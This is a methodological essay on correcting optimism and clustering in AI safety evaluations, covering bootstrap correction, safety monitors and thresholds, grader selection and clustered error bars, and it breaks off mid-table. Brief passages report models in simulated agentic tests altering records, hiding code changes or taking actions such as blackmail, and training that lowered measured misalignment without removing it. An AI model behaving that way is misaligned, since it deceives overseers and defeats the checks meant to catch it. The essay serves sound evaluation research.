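# Cluster bootstrap optimism correction for AI safety evaluations with grouped items

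## Optimism and the ordinary bootstrap correction

Optimism is the amount by which a prediction rule scores better on the data used to fit it than on new data. Statisticians usually estimate it with the bootstrap, refitting the rule to many random resamples of the same data and measuring how far its score drops outside each resample. Medical researchers do this for models that predict illness or death, and when patients are grouped by hospital, they can use the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole hospitals. AI safety evaluations have the same problem whenever someone fits a detector, a threshold or an automatic grader to a set of test items and then reports its score on those items. These items are often grouped too, with many prompts from one template or many attacks from one campaign.

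Suppose a safety team has 1,000 transcripts, each consisting of a prompt to a language model and the model's response. Reviewers have marked 500 of them harmful and 500 harmless. The prompts come from 40 templates, 25 prompts to a template. The team fits a monitor to all 1,000 transcripts. The monitor is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up 20 weighted features of a transcript and converts the sum into a probability of harm. The team then reports how well the monitor separates harmful from harmless among the same 1,000 transcripts. (Neither the team nor any of its figures is real.)

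Each transcript with its label is an *item*, one scored unit of the evaluation. The 25 transcripts from one template form a *prompt family*, which is one kind of *cluster*, a group of items with a common origin. The monitor's *apparent performance* is its score on the items used to fit it. Its *target performance* is the score it would get on new items from a stated population. Optimism is apparent performance minus target performance. For a measure of error, where lower is better, the sign flips. *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule* (Efron, 1983) uses this form, defining optimism as the true error rate minus the apparent error rate.

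Two measures of performance are enough for most purposes. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful transcript higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Medical papers call it the C index or C-statistic when the outcome is yes or no. Squared error is the squared difference between the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and the monitor's predicted probability of harm, averaged over items. If the monitor predicts 0.8, the squared error is 0.04 for a harmful transcript and 0.64 for a harmless one.

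### Why the apparent score is too high

A fitted rule is chosen to lie close to the observed data, so its error rate tends to be lower on those data than on new data. Efron (1986), in *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, gave an example from American football. A logistic regression with two parameters, fitted to 100 kicks, predicted from the distance whether the kicker would score. It got 31 of the kicks wrong, and Efron estimated the bias in that 31% error rate at only 1.2 percentage points. When the same model was fitted to a random 20 of the kicks, it got 8 of them wrong, and the estimated bias rose to 6.6 points.

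The reason, according to the theory in that paper, is that expected optimism depends on how much each item's label affects the prediction for that same item. A single kick hardly moves a two-parameter curve fitted to 100 kicks, but has more effect when there are only 20. For ordinary least-squares regression with $p$ coefficients, $n$ items and noise variance $\sigma^2$, Efron's 1983 paper gives the expected optimism in squared error as $2p\sigma^2/n$.

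Apparent performance can be much too optimistic. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) used data from a trial with 20,207 patients to fit models that predict death within 28 days of an injury, with four real predictors and ten that were noise. A model fitted to all the patients had a C-statistic of 0.815. When they fitted the model to small subsets, its apparent C-statistic ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. In very large subsets, the optimism almost disappeared.

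### Harrell's algorithm

With unlimited money, the team could measure optimism directly by collecting thousands of new transcripts and scoring the monitor on them. The bootstrap instead estimates optimism from the data the team already has. It draws items at random from the data set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set, called a resample, is as large as the original. From five items A, B, C, D and E, one resample might be B, B, D, A, E, which includes B twice and omits C. With 1,000 transcripts, each has a probability of $(1 - 1/1000)^{1000}$, or about 0.368, of never being drawn, so a resample contains about 632 different transcripts on average, many of them more than once.

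Efron worked out the correction for error rates. The version in clinical use, which also covers measures such as AUC, goes by the name of the biostatistician Frank Harrell, and its usual citation is Harrell, Lee and Mark (1996), *Multivariable prognostic models*. It runs as follows, in the notation of Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods*:

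1. Fit the monitor to the original data and record its apparent performance, $\theta_{app}$.
2. Draw a bootstrap resample of the same size.
3. Build a new monitor from the resample, repeating everything that went into building the first.
4. Score the new monitor on the resample, which gives $\theta_{b,boot}$, and on the original data, which gives $\theta_{b,orig}$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for $B$ resamples and average the differences.
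6. Subtract that average from the apparent performance.

In symbols, the estimated optimism and the corrected performance are

$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\theta_{b,boot} - \theta_{b,orig}\right), \qquad \theta_{corrected} = \theta_{app} - \Lambda.$$

Say the team's monitor has an apparent AUC of 0.91, and four resamples give these made-up results:

| Resample | AUC on the resample | AUC on the original 1,000 | Difference |
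|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.90 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.06 |

The differences add up to 0.12 and average 0.03, so the corrected AUC is 0.91 − 0.03 = 0.88. The third resample contained hard transcripts, and its difference was negative. Because single resamples vary this much, four are too few, and Collins and colleagues recommend at least 500. For squared error, lower is better, so the subtraction is reversed and the optimism is added to the apparent error. If the refitted monitors average 0.105 on their resamples and 0.121 on the original data, the optimism is 0.016, and an apparent error of 0.112 becomes 0.128.

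The team deploys the monitor from step 1 and discards the refitted ones. The refitted monitors serve only to estimate how much better a monitor built this way, from this much data, tends to perform on the data used to build it than on new data.

Step 3 therefore has to include every choice that depended on the data. If the team picked its 20 features from a list of 200 because they worked well on these transcripts, it must pick again inside each resample. Steyerberg, Bleeker and colleagues (2003) measured the effect of skipping this in *Internal and external validation of predictive models*. They built models of bacterial infection in feverish children from samples of 376, selecting predictors from 57 candidates. The average apparent AUC was 0.74, and it fell by 0.09 in independent samples. The bootstrap predicted a fall of 0.07 when it repeated the selection of predictors, but only 0.006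 when it didn't.

### Why a resample can stand in for the data

A monitor looks better on the data it was fitted to than on the population the data were sampled from. In the bootstrap, the data set takes the place of the population and a resample takes the place of the data. The monitor refitted to the resample looks better on the resample than on the data set, and the analyst can compute this gap because the whole data set is available. If the data set resembles the population, the two gaps should be similar in size.

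Efron wrote the computation for error rates in a form that shows where the estimate comes from. Let $Q_i$ be the refitted rule's error on item $i$, and let $P_i^*$ be that item's share of the resample. The estimated optimism from one resample is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{n} - P_i^*\right) Q_i.$$

An item missing from the resample has weight $1/n$, an item drawn once has weight zero, and an item drawn three times has weight $-2/n$. The optimism estimate is therefore large when the refitted rule makes many errors on the missing items and few on the items drawn repeatedly. For squared error, the estimate is also a weighted sum over items. For AUC it is not, because AUC compares items in pairs, but the six steps are the same.

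The ordinary correction assumes, as Efron does at the start of his derivation, that the items are independent draws from a single distribution. Only then does drawing items one at a time from the data imitate the way the data arose. The team's transcripts are not independent draws, because somebody wrote 40 templates and filled in each one 25 times. Two transcripts from the same template family are therefore likely to resemble each other in wording, subject and label. An item-level bootstrap draws single transcripts and ignores the families, so it does not imitate how the transcripts were produced. The cluster bootstrap draws whole families instead.

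### How accurate the correction is when items are independent

The method has a good record in the settings for which biostatisticians developed it. In *Internal validation of predictive models*, Steyerberg, Harrell and colleagues (2001) drew samples of 572 to 9,165 patients from a heart-attack trial of 40,830, fitted a logistic regression with eight predictors to each sample, and checked the estimates of model performance against the remaining patients. Bootstrapping gave stable estimates with little bias. Splitting the sample into fitting and testing parts gave estimates that were too pessimistic and varied widely.

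Iba and colleagues ran the larger test, simulating patients modelled on one region of the same trial. They used 80 scenarios with 2,000 simulated data sets each, and computed every correction from 2,000 resamples. They estimated each model's true performance by scoring it on 500,000 further simulated patients. They compared results mainly by events per variable, the number of patients with the outcome divided by the number of candidate predictors. When this ratio was about ten or more, the correction worked well for ordinary logistic regression and generally also for penalised versions and stepwise selection.

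Below that, the correction removed most of the optimism but not all of it. With three to five events per variable and half the patients having the outcome, apparent AUC was too high by 0.07 to 0.16. With eight predictors, the corrected AUC was still too high by 0.03 to 0.04. These data sets are tiny. Eight predictors at three events each require only 48 patients when half have the outcome. When only one patient in 16 had the outcome, the same ratio required 384 patients, and the remaining bias was 0.01 or less. Events per variable is therefore a rough guide, and total sample size also matters. Iba and colleagues caution against generalising too freely because every scenario was based on a single heart-attack data set, with 8 or 17 predictors.

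In real data from 2,188 patients, a model with 17 predictors had an apparent AUC of 0.832, and a model with 8 predictors had 0.819. After correction, the AUCs were 0.811 and 0.810, so nearly all of the larger model's apparent advantage was due to optimism.

The leftover bias in small samples probably arises because step 4 scores the refitted model on the original data as if they were new, although the model was fitted to about 63% of them. Efron's .632 and .632+ estimators, which put weight on the items missing from each resample, are meant to address this overlap. In a 1983 experiment by Efron with five predictors and only 14 cases, the true optimism of the error rate averaged 0.184, but the bootstrap estimate averaged 0.103. With two predictors and 20 cases, the averages were 0.059 and 0.061. A less often mentioned weakness is that the bootstrap estimate was negatively correlated with the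 actual optimism in all five of Efron's experiments (between −0.47 and −0.69), so data sets with unusually optimistic rules tended to get smaller corrections than usual. The method therefore estimates the average optimism of a procedure but is a poor guide to whether one particular monitor was lucky.

With 500 harmful transcripts and 20 features, the team's monitor has 25 events per variable, which would be ample if the transcripts were independent. When a model has few parameters and plenty of data, there may be little optimism to correct. *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (2026) shows theoretically that when the number of predictors stays fixed, the correction shrinks faster than the sampling error as the data grow.

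Many monitors have more inputs than that. A probe, a classifier fitted to a language model's internal activations, may take 4,096 inputs per transcript, which would give the team about one harmful transcript for every eight inputs. *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (2026) examines logistic regression when the number of predictors grows in proportion to the number of items. It proves that when signals are weak and the ratio of predictors to items is small, Harrell's correction leaves AUC too high and squared error too low, and that drawing more resamples does not help. A probe with four times as many inputs as transcripts is far outside the range of that theorem, so the size of the bias is unknown, but there is no reason to expect the correction to do better there.

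The correction can fail for flexible models even with an enormous data set. In *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023) fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to 9.6 million mental health visits to predict suicide within 90 days. Suicide followed 2,318 of the visits, well over ten for each predictor. The bootstrap-corrected AUC was 0.88. Cross-validation, which scores each part of the data with a model fitted to the other parts, gave 0.83, and the model achieved 0.81 on visits from later years. Changes in care over time might explain the last small drop, but not the 0.05 gap between two methods applied to the same data. Coley and colleagues kept the forest's settings fixed across resamples, against the rule in step 3, but they also kept them fixed in cross-validation, so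 this is unlikely to be the cause. They suspect the 63% overlap. The grouping of visits by patient cannot account for the gap either, because their bootstrap drew whole patients with all their visits.

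## Which safety evaluations have optimism to correct

A safety evaluation has optimism only when someone has used the scored items to fit or choose what they are scoring, such as a classifier, a threshold, the wording of a prompt or a version of a model. Many evaluations don't reuse items this way, so they have no optimism to correct. Their scores can still be very uncertain because the items are few or similar to each other, in which case they need wider error bars rather than a correction.

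If an evaluation has nothing to refit, its estimated optimism averages zero over many resamples. Efron's formula weights each item's error by $1/n$ minus the item's share of the resample. Each item's error is the same in every resample and its share averages $1/n$, so its weighted error averages zero. The same is true when resampling whole prompt families of equal size.

### Evaluations that fit or choose something

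The clearest case is a trained monitor like the team's, whose 20 weights were fitted to the same transcripts it is scored on. A score on other data has no optimism if nobody used those data to train the monitor or adjust its settings. Anthropic's *Constitutional classifiers* describes a defence against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's safety training. An updated version did well on synthetic evaluations and increased refusal rates by 0.38%. Figures like these need correcting only if the developer used the test prompts to build the classifier.

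A monitor also needs a threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm. Anthropic set the boundaries of its safety classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to leave a larger safety margin than for other models, and accepted that they would block more harmless requests. A threshold set before anyone looks at the test items adds no optimism. But if a team sets its threshold so that exactly 5 of its 500 harmless test transcripts raise an alarm, the 1% false-alarm rate it reports is a result of that choice, and the rate on new transcripts could well be higher. Choosing one threshold usually causes less optimism than fitting 20 weights, but the bootstrap still has to choose the threshold again in each resample, even if the weights came from other data.

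Many evaluations use a language model to grade responses. A team may try a dozen wordings of the grading instructions and keep the one that agrees best with human labels. Its agreement with those same labels is then an apparent score, and the bootstrap must repeat the choice among the dozen. Taking a grader's rules unchanged from earlier work avoids this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied how training a model on narrow bad advice makes it misbehave on unrelated questions, and used an earlier paper's scoring rules and cut-offs. The grader gave alignment scores only in multiples of five, bunched around the cut-off, but Nadaf changed the pool of prompts and kept the cut-off.

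Nadaf screened the prompts with the same grader and kept more of the kinds that readily led the models to misbehave, so the results apply better to those prompts than to questions in general. The earlier paper found misaligned answers on 20% of samples over 8 selected questions, and on 6% over 48 questions fixed in advance. The two sets may differ in other ways, so selection may not explain the whole gap. A bootstrap of the 8 questions cannot estimate how much of the gap comes from selection, because the rejected questions are not in the data.

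A team might also try ten elicitation prompts, meaning different ways of getting a model to produce harmful answers, and report the one that succeeds most often. Each measured success rate is partly due to chance, and the highest is probably an overestimate, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer who scores ten checkpoints, or saved versions of a model in training, and reports the safest will probably make the model look safer than it is. If the results for all ten prompts or checkpoints are still on file, the bootstrap requires no further training or queries. It repeats the selection on each resample and compares the selected option's score there with its score on the full data.

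### A finished model on fixed prompts

In other evaluations, a developer takes a finished model, runs it once on a fixed set of prompts and counts the bad responses. For the *Grok 4 model card* (2025), xAI wrote queries asking for help with serious crimes, translated them into several languages, and had another model judge whether Grok refused. It then repeated the queries with jailbreaks added. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. If nobody used these items to build or select the model or the grader, the results have no optimism in Efron's sense, and the measured rate is right on average for the population the items represent.

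Any single measurement will still miss the true rate, because another set of prompts would have given another number. Clustering makes this sampling error larger, but here it does not push the score up or down. A model that refuses a query in Spanish will probably refuse it in Russian too, so the Russian version adds less information than a new query would.

The usual tool for this is the design effect. Suppose the team runs a finished model on its 1,000 prompts, 25 from each of 40 templates, and the model complies with 10% of them. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one item's score and $\rho$ the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of that variance that lies between clusters. For $n$ items in clusters of $m$, the variance of the mean is

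$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The expression in square brackets is the design effect. It includes $m-1$ because each item shares its cluster with $m-1$ others. If $\rho$ is 0, the design effect is 1 and clustering doesn't reduce the effective sample size. If $\rho$ is 1, all 25 prompts from a template get the same result, the design effect is 25, and the team has in effect tested 40 prompts.

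With $m = 25$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is $1 + 24 \times 0.1 = 3.4$. Dividing 1,000 by 3.4 gives an effective sample size of about 294, the number of independent prompts that would have given the same precision. The estimate stays at 10%, but its standard error rises by a factor of $\sqrt{3.4}$, from 0.95 to 1.75 percentage points, and the 95% interval widens from ±1.9 to ±3.4 points.

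A correlation of 0.1 is not especially high. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, found an ICC of 0.258 within prompts. It collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, so the design effect was 5.90, and the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. The study is not a safety evaluation, but it reports figures that safety evaluations seldom publish.

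### Clustered standard errors

The design effect needs a value for $\rho$, and in its simple form it needs clusters of equal size. Clustered standard errors need neither. Social scientists developed them, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought them into language-model evaluation. Let $d_{ci}$ be the score on item $i$ of cluster $c$ minus the overall mean. The formula is then

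$$SE_{clustered}^2 = SE_{naive}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i<j} d_{ci}\,d_{cj}.$$

For each pair of items within a cluster, the sum includes the product of their scores' deviations from the mean. When both scores are above the mean, or both are below it, the product is positive and increases the standard error. When items in a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel, and the standard error is close to the naive one.

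Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Miller does not give ICCs, so those in the last column are rough estimates from the published ratios, assuming all clusters in a test are the same size.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Naive error | Clustered error | Ratio | Implied ρ |
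|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |

MGSM is built much like the translated queries that xAI used. If refusals were as strongly correlated across six languages as these mathematics scores were across ten, the design effect would be about 2.4. The card's description alone isn't enough to check this, and refusals may well behave differently from mathematics scores.

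*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that a mixed model, a regression with a random term for each cluster, recovers Miller's formula when all pairs of items within clusters are equally correlated. In the paper's simulations of 250 clusters, the clustered error was on average 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the naive one, depending on the strength of the correlation and the size of the clusters. Mandujano Reyes also found that on weakly clustered yes-or-no data, the software can estimate the variance between clusters as exactly zero, which hides the clustering from the analyst.

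Several answers to one prompt also form a cluster. Collecting them is useful because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) used 20 answers per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. A single answer matched the majority verdict for only 92.5% of prompts, and three answers raised this to 95%. But more answers cannot make up for too few prompts. Miller gives an example with independent questions whose difficulty is spread evenly, where four answers per question halve the variance of the mean score and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller therefore averages the answers to each question first and computes the error from those averages.

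### Four flagged prompts in the Claude 2 card

Anthropic's announcement *Claude 2* describes an internal evaluation that automatically scores the model's responses to harmful prompts. The model card gives counts for a held-out set of 328 prompts, and Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines what can be concluded from those counts. Four responses were scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. With the prompt as the unit of analysis, the rate is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

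Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters more for deployment, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If a flag means at least one bad response out of five, there could have been 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.22% of the total. The card reports only that the problem appeared in about half of the samples for one flagged prompt. Even an exact count would not justify an interval based on 1,640 independent trials, because responses to the same prompt tend to go wrong together. Kaur points out that Anthropic could have settled the matter, with no drawback, by publishing the unit of analysis and either the ICC or the effective sample size.

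The unit is larger still in adaptive red-teaming. If an expert sends a model a hundred probes, each shaped by the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate, and none that described the clustering.

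Effective sample size is a rough guide when harmful responses are rare. If the true rate is 0.5%, a model tested on 1,000 independent prompts has a 0.7% chance of giving no harmful responses. For 40 families of 25 prompts with $\rho = 0.1$, that chance is 8.4% under a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between families. The ordinary binomial formula with the effective sample size of 294 gives 23%. These figures are illustrative and not Kaur's, but they support Kaur's advice to use a beta-binomial interval, or another method that models the dependence, and not to treat the effective sample size as a count of trials.

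### Current practice

Some recent papers handle clustering well. Nadaf had a set of 195 prompt identifiers, many of them repeats or variants of the same question, and collapsed them to 75 clusters before computing intervals. The need was greater in another part of the study, where 5,200 generated answers came from only eight questions. One fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 5.25% of the time in 400 attempts. Resampling the eight questions gave an interval from 0 to 15%, whereas treating the 400 answers as independent would give roughly 3% to 7%. (Eight clusters are few enough to make even the wider interval doubtful.)

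Nadaf also describes an analysis that mistakenly used the 195 rows as its unit and concluded that any effect was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. With 195 units, the smallest effect the design could detect was 0.335 standard deviations. But if rows from the same question add no information, there are only 75 units, and the smallest detectable effect could be as large as 0.54. Nadaf withdrew the bound and kept the weaker statement that the test had found no effect.

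*BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous biomedical requests, has 480 prompts made up of 20 versions of each of 24 scenarios, and its analysis compares the 24 scenario rates. *SameFact* (2026) checks its main results by resampling 43 template families and by leaving out each family in turn. Accounting for these groups changes only some conclusions. In *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), which tests safety evaluation for image generators, the main gap was 0.82 over 10,709 prompts and 0.80 over 1,410 clusters, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.86. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), which studies models that must follow many instructions at once, one apparently harmful effect of rewriting the prompts was not statistically significant when the analysis resampled whole groups of 15 items (p = 0.49).

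All of these analyses except those of *BioDisclose* and *CuRSE-Bench* use a cluster bootstrap, and *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software for it. This bootstrap only recomputes a score or a difference on each resample and refits nothing, so it produces error bars but does not correct for optimism. If the original score is too high, the error bars are placed around that inflated score.

### When the developer trained on the benchmark

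A finished model's score on fixed prompts can also be inflated, because the developer may have trained the model on prompts from the same families. In that case the language model itself is the fitted rule, and its score is inflated for the same reason as a monitor's. Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in its agentic misalignment evaluation, which tests whether models acting as agents take harmful actions such as blackmail. The training lowered the measured rate of misalignment on that evaluation, but not on automated audits that had played no part in the training. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

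Other results support this less directly. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about AIs misbehaving made it less aligned in settings close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after further training and did not carry over to more realistic evaluations. After Anthropic reported substantial progress on the scenarios in the original blackmail work, a follow-up on its Alignment Science Blog found models altering records and hiding code changes in new simulated settings. The new settings may test other weaknesses, so this doesn't prove that the progress was illusory.

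Bootstrapping the finished model's scores cannot detect this inflation. The model stays fixed across resamples, so Efron's formula gives an estimated optimism of zero, however large the real optimism is. To estimate it, the developer would have to repeat the training on each of hundreds of resamples of prompt families, which is infeasible for a large model. Nadaf faced a milder version of the problem when comparing separately trained models. Resampling prompts showed how the comparison would change with other prompts but not with another training run, so Nadaf added a term for the variation between runs. That term accounts for random differences in training, but it does not remove a bias shared by all runs because they used the test families.

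A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark without training on any of its prompts. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, a pseudonymous critic of the Claude 4 system card objects that Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model and used the results to guide training. The critic infers that training continued until the model passed enough of the evaluations, though the card does not say so. Any model released this way would pass by construction. A bootstrap can easily repeat the choice of the best of ten stored checkpoints on each resample, but it can't repeat this process, because different results would have changed what the developer trained next and led to checkpoints that do not exist.

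The bias need not favour the developer. Henselmans and Libert found that Qwen 3 and Llama 3 broke the rules significantly more often on a widely published safety prompt, and on equivalent prompts of about the same length. They suggest that exposure to the prompt in training created a blind spot. Subtracting a standard allowance from every score would therefore be wrong. They recommend testing on families of prompts that have been kept out of circulation. If those families are otherwise comparable to the ones used in training, the difference between the scores on the two sets measures the optimism directly, but this requires knowing which families the developer used.

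## What counts as a cluster, and which new items the score is about

The optimism in a monitor's apparent score depends on which new items the team has in mind. The team might want to know how the monitor will do on more transcripts from its 40 templates, on templates nobody has written yet, or on attacks by another red team against another language model.

### Three targets

Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, use a model of grouped data that makes the three targets exact. Applied to red-teaming, it splits a transcript's harm score into

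$$y = x^{\top}\beta + u + b + \varepsilon.$$

The features predict $x^{\top}\beta$. All transcripts from one red team, or from one tested model, share the shift $u$. All transcripts from one prompt family share $b$, and each item has its own $\varepsilon$. A new item from a known family shares $u$ and $b$ with that family's items in the data, so only $\varepsilon$ is new. An item from a new family but a known red team or model keeps $u$ and has a new $b$ and $\varepsilon$. For an item from a new red team or model, all three are new.

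Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose reviewers give harm scores instead of yes-or-no labels, and the features leave a variance of 0.08 between items in a family, 0.04 between families and 0.02 between teams. The monitor knows which template each transcript came from and adjusts its prediction by that family's average residual. For an unfamiliar template, it uses the average over all 1,000 transcripts. If the feature weights are already known, its apparent squared error is 0.077 on average, and the model gives these results on new items:

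| New items from | Team effect $u$ | Family effect $b$ | Squared error | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The known families | same | same | 0.083 | 0.006 |
| New families, same team | same | new | 0.121 | 0.044 |
| A new team | new | new | 0.161 | 0.084 |

The variance between teams counts twice in the last row because the monitor's average still includes the old team's shift but not the new team's.

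For this monitor, the item-level bootstrap would estimate an optimism of about 0.006. That is almost exactly right for the known families, but only a seventh of the optimism for new families and less than a tenth of the optimism for a new team. A claim that the item-level bootstrap understates optimism therefore needs to name the target.

Rabinowicz and Rosset prove a similar result for cross-validation, which is unbiased when the held-out items are related to the remaining data in the same way as new items are related to the data used for fitting. When the team holds out transcripts at random, others from the same templates stay in the remaining data. A new transcript from a known template also has others from its template in the data, so the estimate is fair. A transcript from a new template has none, so the estimate is too optimistic. Rabinowicz and Rosset criticise the common belief that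 correlated data always invalidate ordinary cross-validation. Their proof covers squared error. Yuval and Rosset (2025) extend it in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* to any loss averaged over items, which includes classification error but not AUC.

The new-team target is the hardest to estimate. If future teams resemble past ones, the model applies, but the analyst needs data from several teams to estimate how much $u$ varies. The team in the example has only its own data, so it could not have calculated the last row. If the new team works differently, perhaps in another language or with a newly invented attack, the features and labels follow a different distribution, a case that Rabinowicz and Rosset's theorems do not cover.

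### Known and unknown clusters in medicine

In *Prediction models for clustered data*, Bouwmeester, Twisk and colleagues (2013) predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery in 1,642 patients of 19 anaesthesiologists. A model with six predictors had a C index of 0.66. Adding an estimated effect for each anaesthesiologist raised it to 0.69, although the ICC was only 3.2%.

The next test used 1,458 patients of 19 other anaesthesiologists at the same hospital. Nobody had estimated effects for these doctors, so the better model was unusable. Two versions without the effects scored 0.68 and 0.67. Both scores are slightly above the apparent 0.66, so the new patients were not harder to predict, and only the gain from knowing the doctor was lost. The difference was larger in simulations with an ICC of 15%, where the C index was 0.85 with the centre effects and 0.77 without them. The models without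 them also scored 0.77 in the wider population of 100 centres, so reporting 0.85 would overstate performance at a new centre by 0.08.

The 0.69 and the 0.85 are apparent scores, so they don't show how well the cluster effects would work for new patients of the same doctors. In *Does ignoring clustering in multicenter data influence the performance of prediction models?*, Wynants, Vergouwe and colleagues tested this with ovarian tumours. They fitted models to 3,506 women from 21 centres and scored them on 2,224 later patients from 15 of the same centres. The C index was 0.91 with the centre effects and 0.90 without. Wynants and colleagues suggest that the gain might have been larger if the centres had changed less between the two periods. A known prompt family can change in the same way if users start filling in the template differently.

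### Splitting by record or by subject

Researchers who predict illness from phones and wearable sensors usually have many records from each person, and they have argued about the closely related choice of whether to hold out single records or whole people.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argue for holding out all of a person's records together when the aim is to diagnose new patients. They imagine diagnosing Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. If each person contributes ten records and the split is random, the algorithm has already seen everyone's speed and gets every diagnosis right by recognising the person. Its accuracy is roughly 50% when it diagnoses someone it hasn't seen.

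Results on real data were similar. Saeb and colleagues trained a random forest to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from phone sensors carried by 30 people. Random splits gave an error of about 2%, even with data from only two people. Holding out whole people gave an error of 27% with two people and about 7% with all 30. They also simulated patients and healthy subjects and measured the true error on ten further subjects. Holding out subjects estimated this error closely, while random splits greatly underestimated it. Each simulated subject was either ill or healthy in every record, as with a template that produces only harmful transcripts.

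In a review of 62 published studies, 28 had split their data by record rather than by subject. The median error was 5.6% in those studies and 13.0% in the ones that split by subject, but the two groups worked on different problems, so some of the gap may not be bias. Some studies still split by record. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a systematic review, describes two that split pooled participant-days at random.

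*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) sets out three views. Max Little, who had reviewed the paper by Saeb et al, argues that clustered records need not depend on each other. If each record comes from picking a person at random from a fixed group and then measuring that person, the records form clusters but are still independent draws from one overall distribution, so a random split is fair. Holding out a person means fitting on one distribution and testing on another. In one clinical data set, Little found an average serial correlation within subjects of only 0.06, yet for one feature, every held-out subject's values were distributed differently from everyone else's.

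Little's mathematics is right, but it applies to new records from the same people. For a new patient, the difference in distributions is part of what the test should measure, because the new patient will also differ from the people in the data. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, states the distinction formally: the expected error should be averaged over subjects if the model will be used on new ones, and conditional on the subject if the model will have that subject's past data. Saeb and colleagues reply that with a random split and a small sample, one could diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. They agree that tracking a known patient requires that patient's earlier data, but they reject the random split even then, because it lets the model use later records to predict earlier ones.

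Little's other objections are harder to dismiss. The estimate from holding out subjects is unstable when there are few subjects and they differ greatly. Holding out a subject may also remove part of the pattern from the training data, leaving a weaker model than the one the researcher will use. And some confounds affect whole groups of subjects. If all the healthy subjects are younger than the patients, a model can learn to detect age, and holding out one person at a time will not reveal this.

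The last problem could easily arise in red-teaming. If one contractor wrote all the harmful templates and another wrote all the harmless ones, the monitor might learn to tell the contractors apart. The score on new families would still look excellent, because the held-out templates would be in the same two styles. Only items written by other people would reveal the problem. Little suggests trying both splits, since an unexpected discrepancy may mean that the model is recognising subjects. Trying both takes almost no compute for a monitor with 20 weights.

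### Pooled and within-family AUC

Using AUC also requires deciding whether the monitor has to rank transcripts from different families against each other. Pooled AUC compares every harmful transcript with every harmless one. Within-family AUC compares only pairs from the same family. If about half the transcripts from each of the 40 templates are harmful, only one pair in 40 comes from a single family, so pooled AUC depends almost entirely on comparisons between families.

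Pooled AUC and within-family AUC can differ widely. Suppose 20 of the templates give harmful transcripts 80% of the time and the other 20 give them 20% of the time. A monitor that scores each transcript only by its template's rate has a pooled AUC of 0.80. Its within-family AUC is 0.5, because all transcripts from a template get the same score. Cluster effects raise only the pooled AUC, because they shift all scores in a cluster equally. In the tumour study by Wynants and colleagues, the C index within centres was 0.88 with or without cluster effects.

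van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, compared the two measures in CRASH, an international trial of patients with head injuries. Their model predicted death within six months from age, motor response and the reaction of the pupils. (They used a version of the C index for survival times.) They fitted it to 2,081 patients in 35 European centres and then applied it to 1,421 patients in 21 Asian centres.

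| Centres | Pooled C index | Mean within centres | 95% prediction interval for one centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 European, used for fitting | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.60 to 0.95 |
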